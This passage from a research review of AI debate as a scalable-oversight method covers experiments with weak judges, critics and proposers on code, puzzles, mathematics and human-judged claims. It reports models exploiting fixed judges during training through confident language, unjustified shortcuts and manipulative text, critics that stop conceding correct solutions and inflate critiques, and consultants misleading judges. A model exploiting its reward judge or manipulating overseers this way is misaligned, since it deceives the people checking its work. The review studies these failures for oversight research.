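In the three successful pairings, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the gpt-oss critic was less accurate than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only slightly more accurate. The judges in these two pairings also checked less of the work themselves when they had a critic.

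One programming problem shows how the process is meant to work. The task was to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible if *s* was less than *n* or above a certain maximum, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

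The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler objection. The program gave the right output for every positive input, but for an input of 0 it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic identified this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The two conditions fit the results but are hard to test with only five pairings. Both held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the study can't show whether both are necessary. Another model, Claude Opus, reviewed the transcripts to produce the checking rates, and no human had verified its classifications.

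Better evidence for the first condition comes from a test in which the researchers kept the same debates but replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. Debate's lead over consultancy on code fell from 14 points to 3. The debate score hardly changed, but the new judge did much better than the old one in consultancy, where there is no critic.

A simpler prompt for the original judge also reduced the lead, to 7 points. The first prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test, which lowered its score in consultancy. With both changes, the lead was 2 points and no longer statistically significant. The team considers 7 points the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so the original prompt's wording may also explain part of the gains there.

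### Checking the critic or copying it

In each successful pairing, the judge's accuracy after debate was within three points of the critic's, so a judge that simply copied the critic's opinion would have done about as well. The June version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* acknowledges this and concludes that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, and recall also dropped sharply for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair.

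This drop in recall is hard to reconcile with checking rates close to 100%. Part of it is probably due to difficulty, since problems that mislead the critic are likely to be hard for the judge too. The checking rates also cover only the verdicts that the judge got right. And a judge can do its own checking but let someone else decide what to check. In nearly all of the reviewed puzzle cases where a judge approved a wrong solution, it had accepted the proposer's rule and tested the answer only against that rule. If the critic has also missed the flaw, nothing prompts the judge to look elsewhere.

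The critics' most common error was missing a flaw. Depending on the pairing, they endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of all cases. They objected to a right solution in fewer than 2% of puzzles, but in 3% to 11% of programming problems. A false objection to a puzzle solution has to fit several visible examples. On code, a critic can misdescribe a program's steps, and a judge who isn't running the program may believe the description. Letting the judge run the program would settle many of these disputes, so part of this capability gap reflects the judge's lack of tools.

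A judge with tools may still fail to act on its own findings. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had otherwise got right. In most of the two Claude judges' reversals from right to wrong, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the note.

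Copying the critic is sensible when the critic is honest and more accurate than the judge, but then the developer could use the critic's opinion without a judge. The judge matters when the critic can't be trusted, and these experiments did not include a critic that was trying to mislead.

### Rebuttals

The exchange after the critic's first statement made almost no difference. In the paper's successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. On mathematics, both Qwen judges scored slightly higher without them. This agrees with the earlier results on QuALITY and the nine tasks, where one round was about as useful as several. A solution followed by one independent critique also takes less compute to produce than a longer exchange.

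Rebuttals may matter more when models are under pressure to win. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and favouring the ones that did best with a weak judge. Adding a rebuttal after the critique made the favoured solutions more accurate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but less accurate on formal proofs. The main tests covered only 28 questions and measured the proposer's accuracy, not the judge's.

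### Two objections from Julian Michael

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, raised two objections in the comments on the team's post. The first was that macro-F1 could be higher for debate even if the judge had learned nothing. Consultancy makes judges approve more solutions, and macro-F1 is lower for a judge who gives mostly one verdict. Michael compared two judges who guess at random, one approving half of the solutions and the other 90%, and gave their scores as 0.5 and 0.18. If half of the solutions are right, the second judge's score is actually about 0.40, so the bias is real but smaller than his example suggested.

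The team replied with the same kind of calculation for their own data. On code, the larger Qwen pair's judge approved 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges who guessed at random but approved at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, about one point apart, while the actual difference was 14 points.

They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which isn't affected by how often the judge approves:

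J = share of right solutions approved + share of wrong solutions rejected − 1

Random guessing gives a J of 0 at any approval rate, and perfect judgment gives 1. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares, equals (J + 1) / 2, so it carries the same information. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, 2026) therefore recommends it for choosing between AI judges. The table shows debate's lead over consultancy, in percentage points, in the five successful pairings.

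| Pairing | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Opus, puzzles | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Larger Qwen pair, code | 14.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Larger Qwen pair, mathematics | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

All five leads remain statistically significant on every measure, so the choice of metric did not create the effect. For puzzles and code, macro-F1 and balanced accuracy give nearly the same result. Michael's worry was justified for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, where the improvement is more than twice as large in macro-F1 as in balanced accuracy. This is probably because macro-F1 rises steeply when a judge that rejects almost nothing starts to reject a few wrong solutions.

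Michael's second objection was that the protocol was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. He thought oversight research should test the adversarial version. The team agreed that their debates were not adversarial and said they wanted to train models with both versions.

This objection is harder to answer with the existing data. The critic was cooperative and followed instructions to be accurate. That is a fair way to test whether a second opinion helps, but the theory of debate relies on rivalry between the two sides. The proposer and critic were also copies of the same model, so they may share blind spots.

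The team's proposed training scheme would restore some of the conflict between proposer and critic. They would compete for reward when they disagreed, receive none when they agreed on a right solution, and be penalised when they agreed on a wrong one. But if the judge's verdict decides which solutions are wrong, the penalty would work only when the judge could find errors that both models had endorsed, and a judge who copies the critic would miss them.

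## Training models against a weaker judge on mathematics

Elasky and colleagues tested judges on solutions from models that had never trained against them. Debate was meant for training, where a judge's mistakes do much more harm. A judge that is wrong about one solution in ten in a one-off test may be wrong more often in training, because the model gets the same reward for a wrong solution the judge approves as for a right one, and so can learn to produce wrong solutions of that kind.

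Two earlier studies trained debaters on questions about stories hidden from the judge and found small effects on accuracy. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a larger test on mathematics problems that the judge could see in full. Adding a critic slowed the model's exploitation of the judge and made the model somewhat more accurate. Two smaller studies from the same year also found that a critic helps, but they raise doubts about whether training the critic helps.

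### How a fixed judge becomes a target

A small calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose the model earns one point for each solution the judge approves. Its average reward is then:

average reward = a × R + (1 − a) × W

Here *a* is the share of problems the model solves correctly, *R* is the share of correct solutions the judge approves, and *W* is the share of wrong solutions the judge approves. If *a* is 0.7, *R* is 0.9 and *W* is 0.3, the average reward is 0.72.

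The model can raise this in two ways. It can get better at mathematics, in which case five more right answers in every hundred add 0.05 × (R − W), or 0.03. Or it can learn a way of writing that gets 80% of its wrong solutions past the judge. That adds 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, which is five times as much, and requires no mathematics. It also weakens the incentive to learn any. R − W has now dropped from 0.6 to 0.1, so the same five right answers would add only 0.005. (R − W is the same quantity as Youden's J, which Elasky and colleagues used to check their results.)

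The judge has not changed, but it has become worse at judging this model because the model now writes different solutions. If the model is also improving at mathematics, that improvement further widens a capability gap that was small at the start of training.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which stronger optimisation and more capable models widened the gap between the reward and what the developers wanted. A better judge helps, but may not solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on medical questions with a weak grader reached its best score on an outside benchmark at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With a stronger grader, the model was still improving at the end of training, although it continued to earn some credit that a panel of stronger graders would have refused.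 Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it, and they propose debate for this purpose.

They also judge success by the model's first answer, since the developer keeps only that answer after training and discards the critic. The critic may therefore exaggerate or even lie, provided that the model learns to give better answers. Arcadia Alignment points out that the judge does not have to be very accurate either, because a reward that favours right answers on average can still improve the model.

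### A larger model and a frozen judge

The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, as the judge and left it unchanged throughout. They trained a model of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. At first, the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems held back for testing, and the larger model could solve slightly fewer. The larger model overtook the judge after a little training.

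In the simplest version, the judge evaluates only the larger model's solution. The debate version adds a critique from a second copy of the same model. Both the proposer, which writes the solution, and the critic reason privately first, and the judge sees only what they then present. The judge votes eight times on each solution. For example, if six votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same underlying model is trained in both roles, with about half of the training examples coming from each. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model using the answer key instead of the judge.

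| Source of reward | Best accuracy on held-back problems | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Held much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | No judge |

Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers, or (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). The gain is only two percentage points. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge-alone peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures pool three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic, but only one run trained on the true answers.

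Even without a critic, a judge that could solve two thirds of the problems trained a model to solve nearly three quarters. A weak judge can therefore train a model to surpass it, at least for a while. As training with the judge alone continued, however, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training with the judge alone, so Kenton and colleagues consider the critic's stabilizing effect more important than the two-point gain.

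They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge approves and rejects, respectively, and FP and TN are the same counts for incorrect solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who guesses scores about 0. In the earlier illustration, 70 of every 100 solutions are correct. The judge at first approves 63 of the correct solutions and 9 of the 30 incorrect ones, which gives a score of 0.61. When it approves 24 of the incorrect ones, the score falls to 0.14.

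The proposer trained more slowly in debate than against the judge alone, which complicates the comparison. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of the examples trained the proposer. At any given step, the proposer in a debate had therefore had much less training and less time to discover the judge's weaknesses. Slower training would normally delay a peak without raising it, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. A run with the judge alone at the same reduced learning rate would help to show how much it explains.

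### What the proposer and critic learned

When trained against the judge alone, the proposer came to rely on unjustified shortcuts, confident language and text designed to influence the verdict. One manipulative habit appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to about 500 by the end, and it checked the mathematics less carefully.

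Such habits may spread quickly because they work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on the answer key overfitted, doing much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The model trained on the judge's verdicts had a much smaller difference in reward between practised and new problems. The researchers suggest that the judge's errors are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to be right, and a few exploitable problems could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

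In debates, the proposer did not develop the same manipulative habits, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, which the judge often found convincing, and to quibble over the wording of problems, which rarely won a majority of the votes. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it hardly ever did, even when instructed to confirm right solutions, because it received more reward for attacking them. Julian Michael had found that the work of Elasky and colleagues lacked this kind of adversarial critic. The result suggests that a critic that is honest when prompted may not stay honest when trained.

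The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques, won on almost every problem, and caused the proposer's accuracy to collapse. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. The benefit of debate in this experiment therefore depends on a word limit that the researchers found by trial and error, with an answer key to check against.

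They also tested whether the critic was failing to find errors or failing to convey them to the judge. In a separate experiment, they froze the proposer and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers think the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too resistant to changing its verdict. Elasky and colleagues' first condition for debate to help is that the critic has more knowledge than its judge, but a critic can evidently meet this condition and still struggle to convey that knowledge.

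### Taking away the judge's reasoning

A judge that can solve two thirds of the problems may not need to pay much attention to a debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the weakened form of the same judge, which could not reason step by step and had to reply in fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They predicted that this judge would depend more on the debaters and benefit more from extra rounds.

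The experiment compared the judge alone, the judge with a critic, and a longer debate in which the proposer could answer the critic. The judge stayed most reliable when the debate included this rebuttal, less reliable with only a critic, and least reliable alone. The trained models' accuracy followed the same order. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal had brought no advantage.

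The rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness. A model trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and a critic. The weakened judge was less reliable at first, but its reliability declined at about the same rate as the ordinary judge's. The researchers infer that how fast a judge's reliability declines may matter more than how reliable it is initially, though starting with a less reliable judge does slow learning.

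This is the best evidence so far that rebuttals can help when nothing is hidden from the judge. They had made little difference on QuALITY, the nine tasks of 2024 and the code problems. The transcripts suggest that rebuttals helped here because they let the proposer correct the critic's false claims. When the weakened judge saw only a critique, the critic could often win by inventing a quotation or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. In the longer debates, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but the debaters also became more aggressive, which Kenton and colleagues did not welcome.

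In one published debate, the problem gives two equations, y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ, and asks for a number derived from x + y. The proposer correctly arrived at 529. The critic named no error but urged the judge to look closely at a step involving a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained its purpose. The judge approved the solution in four sentences that repeated the proposer's figures and dismissed the critique. The verdict was right, but the judge showed little sign of having checked the solution and could have given the same reply to a well-presented wrong answer.

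The cause of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the extra round also reduced how much training the proposer's first answer received. The researchers divided the examples about equally among the turns, so the first answer received all of the training when the judge worked alone, about half when there was a critic, and about a third when there was also a rebuttal. Less training on the first answer could itself slow the exploitation of the judge, but it is less likely to explain why the models also became more accurate.

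### When finding a flaw is not enough

In all these experiments, the judge must decide whether the final answer is right, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues point out that this can make the judge's task harder than debate theory assumes. In theory, a critic makes a hard problem easy by pointing to a single faulty step, but a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. After finding the fault, the judge can no longer rely on the proposer's answer and may have to work out the correct one independently.

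In another published debate, the task was to find the smallest possible value of a product, given a condition on three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower bound for one of the quantities involved and assumed it could be reached. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that no numbers satisfying the condition reach it. The ordinary judge confirmed the objection, then tried several times to find the true minimum and failed. It still ruled against the proposer because the argument was flawed. The verdict was correct because the proposer's answer, about 15.86, was slightly below the true minimum of about 15.97. If the flawed argument had happened to produce the right number, the same verdict would have counted as a mistake.

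Elasky and colleagues had run into the same problem in their first attempts at mathematics. It is worse for a weakened judge, which can follow an objection but can hardly derive an answer in fifty words. A better question for such a judge would be whether the argument is sound.

### An older judge and a critic with the last word

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026, with open models and easier problems. It used the harder questions from MATH, a public collection of competition problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. The team compared four training setups: the judge alone, the judge with a critic, a longer exchange in which the critic spoke last, and true labels.

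With the Llama judge, training with either kind of debate produced more accurate proposers than training with the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training with true labels, as the team had expected. When the team replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, the differences disappeared. That judge could already classify the solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add. The same pattern appeared on grade-school mathematics, but here it shows up in the accuracy of the trained model.

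The Llama judge deteriorated badly during the longer debates. After about 50 steps, it began to reject more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it contained an error. The stronger judge deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly. The proposer kept improving despite this.

A judge that has become too harsh can still be useful for training if it is harsh on both right and wrong solutions, though nothing guarantees that it will be. For each problem, the training method compares eight attempts with one another and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the critic's attacks leave right solutions with an average score of 0.2 and wrong ones with 0.05. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but they still score better than wrong ones, so training continues to favour them.

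Kenton and colleagues' critic preserved the judge's reliability, while this team's critic ruined it. The most obvious difference is that Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words and did not let the critic reply to a rebuttal. In their own early trials without word limits, the critic had also ruined the judge's reliability. They also think that this team, by limiting the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words), artificially weakened a model that would otherwise have found the problems too easy. If so, some of the proposer's improvement may have come from learning to work within the limit.

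The smaller experiment is weak evidence that debate beats the judge alone, because the team ran each condition only once and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline.

### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

For each of the 28 questions in Arcadia Alignment's imitation of training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then judged every combination by answering "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" became the score. Generating the text for one question cost about $500, which helps explain the small number of questions.

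The researchers could then ask what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. With replacement, the chance of keeping the solution with rank *r* in a pool of *N* is:

probability of selection = (r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

Here the solution the judge scores highest has rank *N*. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the chance of selecting it is 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single draw. The same method can make the critic stronger by favouring critiques that lower the judge's score the most. The researchers could therefore increase the pressure on each player separately, which is difficult in real training.

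Selecting solutions with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but on programming problems it made solutions more convincing and less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. But selecting only the strongest critiques made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy on programming, puzzles or formal proofs.

Averages may hide effects in both directions. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critiques helped because the critic sometimes found an input on which the program failed. In one case, a weak critique tried several inputs and found that the faulty formula "accidentally" gave the right result each time, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique found an input where it failed, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. On another question, no critique found a working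 counterexample, and selecting the most persuasive critiques made the results worse.

A follow-up analysis in the comments suggests another reason for the null result. Several unselected critiques may help the judge more than a single critique selected as the most damaging. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, while selecting the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

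This is hard to reconcile with the theory of debate, in which competition makes the critic useful. It also conflicts with a preliminary result from Kenton and colleagues, who found that an existing model used as an untrained critic did no better than the judge alone. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Both findings may be correct. Selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions applies far less optimization pressure than a long training run, and an ordinary critic may be good enough until the proposer has learned to defeat it.

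Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that the model would almost never try at first but would use everywhere once training had rewarded it a few times. The habits that spread through the proposer's solutions in the other experiment were of this general kind, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges the limitation. The null result is therefore better evidence about early training than about later training. Even for early training, the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

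### Is it the gap or the judge?

Kenton and colleagues state that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the gap between judge and model matters, or only the judge's quality. Wang trained two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The judges answered only "Yes" or "No", and all but one were at least as large as the model being trained.

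Most of these judges were therefore stronger than the models, but the models still exploited them. Wang recorded the share of held-back solutions approved by the judge in 11 of the 12 pairings, and it rose in all 11. Accuracy never rose by more than four points, and it fell sharply under the weaker judges. The strongest judge approved a solution that correctly counted three people's drawings as 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

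To compare judges that started out with different error rates, Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the model had used up:

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F₀ is the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted before training, and F is the share it accepts later. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family went from accepting 16% of wrong solutions to 47%, a fooled fraction of about 0.37. A 3-billion-parameter judge went from 27% to 86%, a fooled fraction of about 0.8.

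A judge with a larger advantage over the model did not always hold out longer. In one comparison that Wang had planned in advance, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion model, but its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge. Across all 12 pairings, the final level of exploitation correlated clearly with how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start (−0.69), and only weakly with the gap (−0.30). Judge size alone was a poor predictor, since three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families ended with fooled fractions between 0.37 and 0.85.

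Wang warns that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The study also provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the model, the most important case for oversight research. The only judge smaller than the model it judged was about equally good at the problems. Still, the results show that a judge can be much more capable than the model and fail as a source of reward. Exploitation doesn't require the model to be more capable than the judge, so finding it in an experiment doesn't necessarily mean the experiment has reproduced the difficulty of overseeing a more capable AI.

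### A judge that cannot think and an overseer who is less able

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning, and Arcadia Alignment's and Wang's judges answered in a single word. These are capability gaps, but a capable model restricted in this way may fail differently from a less capable overseer.

Preventing the judge from reasoning in writing mainly limits its ability to calculate. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a 2025 study that combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that written reasoning helps mostly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU's exam questions, models did almost as well without it, except where the question or the answer contained an equals sign. A judge without written reasoning therefore keeps nearly all of its knowledge. It may recognise a theorem that an untrained person has never heard of, yet be unable to add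 three numbers. A less able human overseer might instead have little advanced knowledge but plenty of time to check one simple step.

That difference matters for debate because a judge with no room to work through a problem may be unable to check even the single step that a critic points to, and has to go by how convincing each side sounds. This may partly explain why the weakened judge is susceptible to bluffs. If so, results with this judge could understate how much debate would help a slow but careful overseer, and overstate how much an overseer needs the rebuttal.

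Removing the reasoning can also make a judge easier to exploit than one would expect from its accuracy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with and without reasoning to imitate a larger model's ratings of answers to general requests. The two kinds of judge performed fairly similarly on a fixed test, but models trained against the judges without reasoning soon exploited them, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. The larger model gave high ratings to models trained against a reasoning judge with only 4 billion parameters.

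Those high ratings were misleading, because the trained models had learned to deceive the larger model too. Reasoning changed the form of the exploitation but did not prevent it. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the better judges had learned from the larger model's written reasoning as well as its scores, and Liu and colleagues found that learning from the written reasoning was essential.

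Arcadia Alignment found a smaller effect when it let one of its judges reason about the programming problems. The proposer's accuracy improved when the judge worked alone, but hardly changed when there was a critic. The critic, a stronger model, seems to have provided more useful information than the judge's own extra reasoning did. If that holds in full training, a judge's ability to reason matters less once it has a good critic. However, the test covered only a few questions from one subject.

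Researchers should at least measure how weak the weakened judge is. Kenton and colleagues report the ordinary judge's solve rate but not the weakened judge's, so the claim that the weakened judge could not re-solve the problems is inferred from its fifty-word limit. But models can do some reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests how much, using 43 benchmarks and the time people need for each question. A similar measurement for each judge would show whether two experiments that both forbid reasoning create gaps of similar size.

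Kenton and colleagues note that their judge also differs from a human overseer because its design and training are similar to those of the model it judges, whereas a person may make different kinds of mistakes. They consider this similarity less of a problem if developers use earlier models to judge later ones. But then the earlier model would presumably be allowed to think. A closer test would put no limit on the judge's thinking time and use only problems that it repeatedly fails to solve. This would prevent the judge from solving the problems itself but leave it able to check an argument.

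## Judges who lack specialist knowledge

A person who oversees an AI in an unfamiliar field doesn't know enough to tell which answer is right, even if the question is short and involves no hidden text or calculation. This is almost the opposite of the difficulty in the mathematics experiments, where the weakened judge kept its knowledge but could not work through a problem. Two studies have tested debate with human judges who lacked specialist knowledge, and in both it made them more accurate. It is less clear whether these judges lacked information or capability.

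### Ten unfamiliar topics

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments on ten developments in science and technology, including exascale computers, bioprinted organs, images of black holes and mirror-image molecules. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each development, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One true statement is that in 2022 a machine called Frontier became the first public exascale computer, able to perform a billion billion calculations per second. In the false version, it became the first public petascale computer, which would make it a thousand times slower.

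Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. It had no documents to quote, so it argued from what it had learned in training. The researchers told their 507 human participants not to consult the internet, chatbots or books, so a judge could check a claim only against their own knowledge and the other debater's arguments.

Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that exascale computers exist or that nobody has built one yet. The researchers called those who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the groups roughly equal, dropping some responses at random if necessary. Participants then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence, and read a debate or questioned a consultant. In the main experiments, they then answered the same specific question again.

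Each false specific statement fits the false general one, so someone who thinks exascale computers don't exist will tend to get the question about Frontier wrong. The debaters also had to argue in line with the general statements. In a debate about US policy on supersonic passenger flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other, who had to maintain that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed, argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle that dispute, so these debates may partly work by reminding people of things they already know.

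This rule probably made the false side easier to defeat. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), found that models are less persuasive when they defend positions they don't hold. A debater that believed a false statement might be harder to beat.

### How people changed their answers

In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). The accuracy of another 80 people in assigned consultancies did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

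Judges in the debate group who changed their answers mostly switched from wrong to right. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. The group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have tended to rise even if everyone had guessed again, but the judges did not change their answers at random. After consultancy, 16 of the 39 who were wrong and 18 of the 41 who were right changed their answers, so the consultant moved judges in both directions about equally.

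The size of the improvement is less certain. In two other experiments, people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Before the discussion, accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither change was significant by itself. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. About ten points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than the 16 points in the main experiment.

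The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the evidence that debate helps. People's final scores were 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference of about nine points with a standard error of nearly eight. Another reason to prefer debate is that people's confidence rose by ten points after it, compared with 16 points after consultancy, which didn't improve their accuracy.

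People who started with the false general belief gained the most from debate, with their accuracy rising from 20.0% to 44.4%. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned about the topic as a whole by asking 89 of them about a detail that had not been debated. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

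No subject experts checked the statements, and some of the false ones may be partly true. The false statement about supersonic flight is that the United States funded research into it but changed its priorities after concluding that it wasn't viable. The government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971.

### COVID-19 claims with sources the judge could not read

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject on which many people already had strong opinions. They used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. After surveying 650 people, they chose as judges 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and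 judges could ask questions between rounds.

The AIs in this study could cite sources. For each claim, the researchers gathered web pages that supported the true answer and others that contained misinformation, so both sides had something to cite. The judges saw the citations but had no access to the sources. The researchers told some of the model judges to count evidence as verified if it came with a link, which is a much weaker check than the quotation tool in the hidden-story experiments.

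In one published consultancy, the consultant persuaded the judge to reject the true claim that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. The consultant, which had to deny the claim, cited a study of an outbreak in a restaurant in Guangzhou, China. The study supported the claim, but the consultant blamed the direction of the airflow rather than the air conditioning itself. The judge began 75% confident that the claim was true and ended 100% confident that it was false.

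Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The next table compares the main results for people in both studies. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show how often judges changed a right answer to a wrong one and how often they corrected a wrong answer.

| Topic and format | Before | After | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
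|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 11% | 35% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 44% | 41% |
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 15% | 45% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 31% | 46% |

Consultancy corrected wrong answers at least as often as debate did, but debate led to higher accuracy because judges kept more of their right answers. In a debate, one debater defends the right answer, while a consultant can argue against it unopposed. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started out right and then faced a consultant arguing the opposite kept their answer only 49% of the time.

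The groups in the COVID-19 study were not fully comparable. All 68 participants did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful. They started out only slightly more accurate, but careful people may be harder to talk out of a right answer.

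Both studies also used assigned consultancy, but a consultant who is usually right would talk people out of fewer right answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) tested a setup closer to this with 192 people and questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They talked to GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right on three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

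People who had read both sides reached 73% accuracy and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong, though. This matches what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges in open debate.

### Model judges that already knew the answers

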